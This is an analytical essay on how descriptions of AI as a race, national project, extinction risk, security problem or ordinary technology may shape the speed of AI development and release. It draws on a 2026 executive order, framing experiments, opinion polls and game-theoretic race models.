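# How the Framing of AI Risk Affects the Pace of AI Development and Deployment

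## How wording could change the speed of AI development

Framing an issue means describing it in a way that emphasizes some of its features and obscures others. People describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between companies or countries, a national project, a threat of human extinction, a security problem, or a technology that will spread gradually, as earlier ones did. Each description suggests how fast to build and release AI. These descriptions may change what governments, investors and AI companies do, or may only justify what they would have done anyway.

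In 2026, the Trump administration described one policy in two of these ways within a month. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before releasing it widely. Participation is voluntary, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). While officials were still working on the idea, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models should come out once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides which medicines may be sold in the United States. Two weeks later, Trump postponed signing a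 draft, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*).

Calling the 30 days a safety inspection makes it seem obvious that the model may have a defect, that someone outside the company should look for it, and that the search requires a month's wait. If the same period is called a delay in a race, the month seems simply lost, because the rival keeps going. The inspection label leaves out the need for a standard to inspect against, which the agencies still had to write in June 2026. The race label leaves out the size of the lead, which determines how much the delay matters. Thirty days is most of a six-week lead but very little of a two-year one.

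### Frames, metaphors and framing effects

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some features and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. In a standard definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that people frame an issue when they pick out certain parts of it and make those parts "more salient", where salient means easier to notice, find meaning in or remember. He adds that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

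A metaphor is narrower than a frame, because it presents one kind of thing in terms of another. Lakoff and Johnson (2003) argued in *Metaphors we live by* that metaphors organise what people do as well as how they talk. For example, English speakers treat argument as war when they talk of attacking positions, defending their own, and winning or losing. In a culture that treated argument as a dance, participants would aim at a balanced performance, and an outsider might not recognise this as arguing. The evidence is mostly linguistic, so it supports the claim that the vocabulary of war pervades argument better than the claim that people would argue differently without it. Still, the word "race" could plausibly affect AI development in a similar way. A race has a finish line and a winner, and someone who thinks in those terms may ask who is ahead before asking where the finish line is. Other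 frames are literal, as when an official calls AI a security problem because criminals use it to break into computers.

A framing effect occurs when a description changes someone's belief or decision without adding any new facts. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In the experiment, 72 percent of subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the experimenters described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

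Descriptions of AI rarely come in such matched pairs. "Inspection" and "delay" can both be true of the same 30 days, but they bring different considerations to mind. In another of Entman's examples, which is closer to this case, a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question emphasized civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when the question emphasized public health. With this kind of wording, there is no sharp line between a framing effect and a useful reminder. A regulator who hears "delay" and starts to worry about China may be responding to a consideration that already deserved weight.

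### What each description of AI recommends

Entman writes that a frame can define a problem, name its cause, judge the parties morally, and propose a remedy. American news coverage of the Cold War often did all four, presenting a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their conduct as atheistic aggression, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not do all four, and a single sentence can do several.

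The race frame presents AI development as a contest that one company or country will win by being first. The project frame presents it as one organised effort with a goal, a budget and someone in charge, like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | A rival may get there first | The rival's effort, and rules that slow the home side | Leading is a duty; delay is reckless | Build and release faster; shorten reviews |
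| Project | A great goal lacks an organised effort | Scattered money, talent and authority | Failing to try is negligent | Pool resources under one leadership |
| Extinction | AI beyond human control could kill everyone | Developers who build what they cannot control | Nobody may gamble with everyone's lives | Pause or cap the most capable systems |
| Security | Attackers could use AI against banks, power grids or armies | Dangerous abilities in the wrong hands | Careless release endangers the country | Test first; restrict access; equip defenders |
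| Ordinary technology | Particular uses do particular harms | Poor products and weak institutions | Alarm and hype both mislead | Apply existing law; let adoption take its time |

In practice, the frames are tied less firmly to their remedies than they appear in the table. The security frame supports both keeping a model from the public and getting it quickly to the people who defend hospitals and power companies, and the June order pursued both aims. Someone who accepts the problem and the cause in the extinction row can still reject its remedy and conclude that a careful developer should race to reach the dangerous technology before a careless one does.

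### From words to beliefs, decisions and pace

Pace means how fast AI advances and reaches users. Wording changes it only if an audience comes to believe something it would not have believed under another description, someone with authority decides differently because of that belief, and the decision speeds up or slows down the work. Any of these steps can fail. Entman warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee influence on readers, since what they notice depends partly on ideas they already hold.

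Regulators, funders and developers affect the pace of AI development in different ways. A regulator can require a pre-release review, in which a government or outside body examines a model before the public can use it, and can set the length of that review. It can also license developers, restrict chip exports, or decline to act. Funders, including governments and private investors, decide how much money to provide, when, and on what conditions. Developers choose what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. They also choose whether to submit to a voluntary review. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in the week of the June order that it would, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. These decisions can affect pace through ordinary scheduling. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government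 Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

Different measures of pace can give different results. Spending may rise because companies are building more or because chips cost more. The size of a training run, which engineers count in arithmetic operations, doesn't capture progress that comes from better methods. Release dates, testing time and the length of official review are useful for measuring deployment (releasing systems and putting them to use), but less so for development (building more capable ones), because a company can train its next model while the government examines the current one. Official review may also delay release by less than its length suggests. If a developer tests a model for 45 days, a 30-day government review causes no delay if it runs during the last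 30 days of testing, but adds a month if it starts when testing ends.

Warnings about AI may also speed up its development, even when the speaker wants the opposite. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million social media posts. They identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates in which people advance competing frames. They suggest that a warning loses detail as it spreads, so that "superintelligence is coming, so regulate the industry" becomes "superintelligence is coming", which investors see as an opportunity. They offer this plausible mechanism for others to test, and state that they did not measure the causal effect of frames on AI development.

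### How analogies enter law and policy

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) is the fullest survey of the subject. It collects 55 analogies for AI and lists the concerns each raises for policymakers. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to competition between states. People who treat AI as ordinary information technology tend to expect business as usual and the normal rules for products. Maas argues that such comparisons influence what engineers and investors build, how academics study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies officials consider, and how legislators and courts classify a new technology.

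Some of the examples directly concern the speed of development. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles through a bad period for the industry. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, official campaigns denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers came to insist that computers were tools for thinking and could not think, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then, the American military research agency DARPA had begun a ten-year, $1 billion programme to build machines that think. It is hard to attribute this difference to the metaphor alone, because the state that rejected the idea of a thinking machine also controlled research funding. Early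 Soviet work on computers, which the military valued, continued despite the campaigns.

The effect of the word "cyberspace" is similarly uncertain. The American military described the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and Maas links that description to the creation of US Cyber Command. The word may have widened the military's role, or officers who wanted a wider role may have liked the word.

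Maas's case is strongest in the courts, where the way a thing is classified largely decides how the law treats it. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may share some of that protection. If they treat the chatbot as producing its own content, the maker may be liable for its false statements, and Maas expects that this would significantly reduce the profits from many chatbots. The comparison judges choose could therefore slow deployment without new legislation.

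In other cases wording has a weaker influence, and Maas does not present its influence as absolute. In one experiment that the review cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than people who read of it as a "virus". Those policies still won a majority in both groups, so a legislature that followed the majority would have passed the same bill either way. The FDA comparison shows that an analogy can still partly shape policy after it has been rejected. The June order rules out compulsory licensing, but an article in Just Security pointed out that the order also sets up the benchmark that a compulsory system would need.

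The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to most analogies in arguments about AI risk. He argues that speakers choose them for the image they evoke rather than because they are the closest comparison available, and that audiences then mistake the image for a model of how AI will behave. One example compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should not be a golden retriever. The chimpanzee analogy shows that an AI could turn on its makers but gives no reason to think this is likely. He prefers detailed arguments about how the systems work, and he applies the same standard to reassuring analogies, such as comparing AI to Google Maps.

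One reply is that nobody has a tested theory of systems that do not yet exist, so the proposed alternative also rests on intuition. Barnett's own expectations, for example, are what he calls a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The reply has some force, but it does not justify the chimpanzee comparison. Barnett shows that speakers could have used other comparisons, but not why they chose the ones they did, and he concedes that in the chimpanzee case the reason is hard to know.

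### Three rival explanations

If people choose an analogy because it suits a conclusion they already hold, the analogy did not lead them to that conclusion. Similarly, when wording and the pace of AI development change together, the wording may not have caused the change in pace. The effect of a frame on pace is the difference between the pace under one description and the pace under another, with the facts and people's interests held constant. For a real decision, we can observe only one of the two, so three other explanations remain possible.

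One objection to the claim that wording affects the pace of AI development is that people choose words to suit their interests. A company that would profit from an early release has reason to call a review a delay, and an agency that would run the review has reason to call it an inspection. Entman describes the frame in a news story as "the imprint of power", a record of who competed to control the text. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied overnight against the May draft before Trump publicly defended the postponement as protecting the lead over China. The race language may therefore have justified a decision that lobbying had already produced. But lobbyists choose their wording carefully because they expect it to persuade someone, so a self-interested frame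 can still have an effect. The objection holds only if the decision would have been the same with different wording, and the best evidence for that is a speaker who changes the description but keeps the policy.

Events may instead change both the words and the decisions. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Goldman describes an administration that had opposed AI oversight but, after Mythos, considered it in the language of national security. The new information about the model's abilities could have produced both the security language and the draft order, without either causing the other. This explanation fits less well when the language changes before the event, or when two governments learn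 the same facts but describe them differently and act differently.

Finally, the frame may be accurate. If China is close behind and whoever comes first gains a lasting advantage, then "race" is an accurate description, and an official who shortens a review is responding to a real situation. One way to test this is to check what the description implied would happen, whether it happened, and whether the people who relied on the description changed course when it did not. Belief in a race can also be self-fulfilling. Two companies that each hurry because they believe the other is hurrying will soon be in a real race, so a race that is real in 2026 may not have been real when people first announced it.

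## Experiments on how wording changes public opinion

Survey experiments can compare two descriptions of the same facts, which a single real decision does not allow. Researchers write two versions of a text and show each to a random half of the participants. With enough participants, the two groups have roughly the same interests and prior beliefs, so a difference in their answers comes from the wording or from chance. The effects of interests and beliefs are harder to separate from the effect of wording in real decisions, but the participants in these experiments have no power over how fast anyone builds AI.

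### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the crime experiment that Maas cited, from *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in Addison, a fictional city. The report described crime either as a wild beast that preyed on the city and lurked in its neighbourhoods or as a virus that infected the city and plagued its neighbourhoods. Both versions had the same statistics, including a rise from 330 murders a year to more than 500. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (better schools, jobs, a search for root causes). Enforcement accounted for 74 percent of the answers from students who read about a beast and 56 percent from those who read about a virus.

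The gap was almost as large when the two versions differed by a single word. Among 253 adults online, 71 percent of those who read one version proposed enforcement, against 54 percent of those who read the other. The gap disappeared when the word was not used to describe crime. When participants only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, 64 and 65 percent of the two groups proposed enforcement.

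Two further experiments bear more directly on how officials work, because participants had to choose which issue to investigate before giving advice. Forty percent of those who read the beast metaphor chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, though each group had only about 90 people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that readers use an early metaphor to interpret what follows. If so, "race" would matter more in the title of a briefing on AI than in its closing line.

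Only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most of the others pointed to the crime statistics. If people are unaware of the effect, an official who sincerely denies that race language influenced a decision could be wrong. In later experiments, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found that the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies.

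Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these results. The original experiments had no neutral version, so they could not show whether the beast metaphor had made people more punitive or the virus metaphor had made them less so. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version that began "Crime is a problem". For some readers, they also removed phrases that fitted both metaphors, such as the one about the city's weakened defence systems. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments.

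The first three experiments had about 250 people each, which gave them little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026 people, enough to detect a small effect most of the time. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version, so readers of the beast version were, if anything, slightly less punitive than the others.

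Reading about crime seemed to affect people's views, whatever the wording. In the American experiment that asked for their views before and after reading, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Some of this may be a sensible response to the facts, since the earlier question was about the ten largest American cities and the later one was about a city where crime was rising fast. Still, the result suggests that an article about Chinese AI might increase support for moving faster by bringing China to mind, even if the writer never calls the situation a race.

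Thibodeau and Boroditsky then adjusted the rules for classifying answers, reanalysed the data from the four experiments, and found the effect after all, according to *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016). *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reported that public opinion about crime had shifted, and that new experiments also found an effect of the metaphor. There is a reasonable case for updating the rules. The 2013 scheme, for example, counted neighbourhood watches as enforcement, which is debatable. But an effect that appears only when researchers reclassify existing answers is weaker evidence than one they predicted under fixed rules.

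The German study is inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring had 115 usable participants, about a quarter of whom proposed enforcement and reform equally. Without those mixed answers, the beast version produced more enforcement proposals, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With the mixed answers included, as in the original procedure, the difference was not significant. They call this a successful replication, which seems to overstate the result.

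*Real, but Limited*, by Amsalem and Zoizner, combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing and found real but limited effects, which is also a fair summary of the crime studies. An 18-point effect from a metaphor is probably close to the largest to expect, and changing one word may have almost no effect.

However, a frame can be present without its usual vocabulary. In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis distinguish metaphors that depend on particular words from those that depend on an underlying idea. Election coverage that dwells on who is ahead in the polls presents the election as a contest even if no reporter writes "race". Similarly, an article that compares American and Chinese models score by score uses much of the race frame. Experiments that swap one noun for another cannot measure the effect of such coverage.

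### Three articles about an arms race with China

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe addressed AI and pace more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), a research group then part of Oxford University. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. A control group read nothing more, while the other respondents read one of three continuations, which are reproduced in the Center's *Appendix B*.

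The nationalist article reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked official memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The article on war risks warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not fully understand or control, and ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. A "common humanity" article repeated this warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but that researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

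All respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

| Group | Agree: invest more in military AI | Disagree: invest more in military AI | Agree: cooperate with China |
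|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist article | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War-risks article | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common-humanity article | 50% | 13% | 51% |

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, Zhang and Dafoe conclude that the messages did little to change people's preferences, except that the article on the risks of war decreased agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

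The 27 percent appears to describe the fall in the average score, not the share of people who changed their minds or a percentage-point drop in support. The share who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by about 6. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from -2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and gave people who answered "I don't know" the overall average. On that scale, the published percentages give a mean of about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 among readers of the war-risks article. The difference is about 0.17 of a point before rounding, which is 27 percent of 0.61.

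That percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the five answers were numbered 1 to 5, the means would be 3.61 and 3.45, and the same change in opinion would be a fall of less than 5 percent. The result is better described as a shift of one-sixth of a point on a five-point scale, in a group where supporters of military investment still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Readers of the common-humanity article saw the same warning about accidents and uncontrollable weapons, but their support for military investment did not fall. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled the effect of the warning. The shift could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements allow six comparisons with the control group. If these were independent and there were no real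 effect, the chance of at least one statistically significant result by the usual test would be about one in four.

Zhang and Dafoe tested whether a further argument for or against racing changes the views of people who have just read that a race is under way. Their experiment is often relevant to arguments about the race frame, but it did not vary that frame. The control group also read about an arms race, and the statement on military investment mentioned falling behind China. A test of the race frame itself would need a group that read about the same spending by the same two countries without the words "arms race" or any suggestion of a contest.

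This may explain why the nationalist article failed to increase support for military spending. Many respondents may also have already believed that the United States was falling behind, which would have left the article less room to change their views. In a separate question in the same survey, 53 percent rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States gave it one of those ratings. This perception was stronger by 2026, when Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead in AI as to say the United States was, although many were unsure.

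Most respondents also did not see beating China and cooperating with it as opposites. Across the whole sample, agreement with one policy was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of -0.05). Even among readers of the war-risks article, the correlation was only -0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

In a simpler wording test in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, with each respondent seeing one version. Between 81 and 84 percent agreed with each version, which left little room for the wording to change opinion, and the differences were not significant.

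### Human-like language and explicit warnings

A more recent experiment compares the effect of vocabulary with that of content. Critics of the AI industry often object to phrases that attribute thoughts or decisions to software, because they think such phrases exaggerate what it can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how such phrases affect readers, using 815 people in the United States. They took published articles about language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix, and edited each into two versions. In one passage, the first version said that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to the mechanisms behind them.

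Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the combined results favoured the conclusion that human-like wording made no meaningful difference. The remaining outcome, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The statistical method Hou and colleagues used can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, so the 12 results are stronger than a failure to find an effect. Hou and colleagues do not rule out small effects that build up over years of exposure.

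A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this change was overwhelming by the study's measure. They also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The result for loss of human control, which is central to most extinction warnings, was inconclusive.

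Hou and colleagues compared these 97 readers' answers only with their own earlier answers. This is a modest weakness for the social impact result, since the question was simple and the change was large, but a serious one for the safety testing result, because the questions changed between the two surveys. If people tended to answer the later questions more pessimistically, confidence would have fallen even if the articles had no effect. The other four groups took the same two surveys, so subtracting their average change from that of the 97 readers would have corrected for much of this problem.

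These readers received new claims and arguments as well as a new description, so their change of view is better evidence that warnings can persuade than that framing works. It is also unclear how this change would affect the pace of AI development and deployment. Someone who loses confidence in safety testing may want a longer review before release, or may decide that review is pointless and that only a ban would help.

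Extinction warnings might also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, or people may be able to worry about both. Hou and colleagues' data cannot show which is true, because none of their questions measured how much participants worried about present harms.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. A moderated conversation with counterarguments and audience questions followed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50 to 70 percent.

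The median makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and a few people switching ranges moved the median from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

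The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. The results cover 89 of the roughly 180 people who chose to attend a talk with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey. The results are reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change some newcomers' views for at least the rest of that evening.

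### Polls that force a choice

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other pollsters had used the same sentence, so the results can be compared across audiences. Before the talk, 93 percent of the Harvard attendees agreed, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulating AI, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of these differences, which reach about 53 points, may reflect changes over time, but responses can vary far more between audiences than they did between framings in the experiments above.

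Respondents can agree with the sentence about global priority without giving anything up, which suits a sponsor that wants to show broad support for action. Results differ when respondents must choose between safety and a lead over China. The policy consultancy Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and responsible development, "even if this meant other countries like China taking the lead". Forty-three percent chose the frontier and 35 percent chose responsible development. Public First has no obvious stake in either answer, though its clients may.

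| Poll | Question | Cost stated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Should reducing extinction risk from AI be a global priority? | None | 70% agree |
| Center for the Governance of AI, control group | Should the US cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race? | Some American advantages | 49% agree |
| Center for the Governance of AI, control group | Should the US invest more in military AI? | A possibly worse arms race | 49% agree |
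| Public First | Frontier or responsible development? | Other countries may take the lead | 43% frontier, 35% responsible |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | How important is it that the US leads in AI? | None | 43% extremely or very important |

These results are compatible. A person could want extinction risk to be a global priority, want the United States to lead, and still hesitate when asked to choose. An advocate for regulation can accurately quote the 70 percent, and an opponent can accurately quote the 43 percent who chose the frontier, because the figures come from different questions.

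The forced choice also contains a large part of the race frame, because respondents must accept that responsible development could hand the lead to China, which is one of the main points in dispute. Someone who thinks that careful testing makes American products more attractive, or that the lead is too large for a month's review to matter, has no way to say so. People on the other side could object to the word "responsible", since few people like to choose the alternative to it. A neutral version of this question is hard to write because any statement of what would be given up for safety implies something about how close the race is.

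Public First's other results suggest that Americans want neither the fastest nor the slowest course. More people thought a policy was a bad idea than a good one in only three cases: a ban on new AI research, more government funding for it, and a new tax on the use of AI models. This leaves a broad range of acceptable policies, including most of the reviews and standards that officials debate.

### From opinion to decisions

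Even a large change in these answers would be several steps away from a change in the pace of AI development or deployment. Survey respondents spend a few minutes with one description, answer immediately, and face no consequences. Officials hear competing descriptions from companies, advisers and foreign governments over months, and usually know more about the subject. That knowledge could make them less susceptible to wording, as the pattern among Soares's listeners weakly suggests. It could also give them more arguments for whatever policy fits the frame they prefer.

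Voters have some influence on officials through elections such as the November 2026 midterms, but a legislator who hears that 46 percent of the public supports more military AI, rather than 49 percent, has little reason to vote differently. A shift of that size would matter only in a close election where AI was a leading issue. Public opinion has even less influence on investors and company executives, except where it affects sales, recruitment or the threat of regulation.

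No published experiment appears to have tested the race frame on the officials, investors or engineers who determine the pace of AI development. Surveys of policymakers record their attitudes to AI regulation, but a survey that gives everyone the same wording cannot show how a different wording would change the answers. The participants in the experiments above were students, online workers and members of the public, and none had to say how long a review should last or when a company should release a model.

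Such an experiment would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give several hundred officials the same test results for a new model and the same estimate of China's position. One group would read about a 30-day safety inspection, another about a 30-day delay in a race with China, and a third about a 30-day period of government access. Each official would then recommend how many days the period should last. Similar experiments could ask investors how much to put into a company and engineers how much testing to do before release. The main obstacle would be recruiting enough busy people, since detecting a small effect can require about a thousand participants, as the crime studies found. A smaller experiment could still show whether the race frame changes recommendations by weeks or hardly at all.

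## When calling AI a race makes it one

Race language can be self-fulfilling, since each side may hurry because it believes the other is hurrying. Whether this happens depends on what each side expects to gain by coming first, and to lose by coming second or causing a disaster. An experiment on individual officials would miss this effect.

### What the word "race" assumes

A race has a finish line, a prize for the winner, and little or nothing for whoever comes second. When people call AI a race between countries, the finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In the strongest versions of this claim, the prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently.

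Critics of the race framing first object that AI has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare that military AI is instead an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. They add that AI knowledge leaks out, so rivals quickly copy what the leader has learned.

It is harder to judge how much coming second would matter. An article for the Lowy Institute points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that being the second, third or fourth country to have the bomb mattered as much in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race may therefore depend on how powerful the technology is and how hostile the rivals are, and people can disagree about the rivals even when they agree about the technology.

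### Why racing teams give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

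In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

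Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

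With two teams, maximum enmity and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between the two teams leads both to choose complete safety. A higher μ also reduces the danger, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

More surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. With maximum enmity and a μ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

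| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team knows how strong the others are, a leader far ahead takes full precautions, but a leader with a close rival cuts them until the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own further.

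At low enmity, however, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With enmity at 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

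Later models support the 2013 model's result on the number of teams more clearly than its result on knowledge. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that an industry with a fixed pool of resources puts more of them into speed when it is split among more firms. Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. The results on knowledge probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and make no agreement, whereas firms that hope to hold each other to a slower pace need to see what the other is doing.

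Race language could affect two quantities in the 2013 model, the enmity between teams and how much they know about each other's progress. An official who says that a Chinese victory would end American freedom may raise enmity, and the leading team may learn from constant reports of who is ahead that its rival is close. But the model cannot show that AI is a race, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be powerful enough to make winning matter.

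### A worked example with three outcomes

A smaller example shows how much the prizes matter. Two developers each choose to go fast or be careful. The chance of disaster is 2 percent if both are careful, 15 percent if one goes fast, and 20 percent if both do. If only one goes fast, it always comes first. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. First place is worth 100. A disaster harms both developers equally and leaves no prize for either.

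Each entry below is what one developer can expect on average. When both move at the same speed, the expected prize is halfway between the prizes for first and second place.

| Choices | Second place worth 0, disaster costs 100 | Second place worth 0, disaster costs 400 | Second place worth 90, disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47 | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 400 = 41 | 0.98 × 95 − 0.02 × 100 = 91.1 |
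| Fast against a careful rival | 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70 | 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25 | 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70 |
| Careful against a fast rival | 0.85 × 0 − 0.15 × 100 = −15 | 0.85 × 0 − 0.15 × 400 = −60 | 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 100 = 61.5 |
| Both fast | 0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 400 = −40 | 0.80 × 95 − 0.20 × 100 = 56 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma if second place is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −100. Each does better by going fast, whether its rival is careful (70 against 47) or also goes fast (20 against −15). Both therefore go fast and get 20 each, though they would have got 47 each if both had been careful.

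Raising the loss from a disaster to 400 changes the developer's best choice, which is now to match its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but fears being the only one to show it. With these numbers, caution is the better choice only if the developer thinks the rival is more than about 56 percent likely to be careful too.

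If second place is worth 90 and a disaster costs 100, caution is better whatever the rival does.

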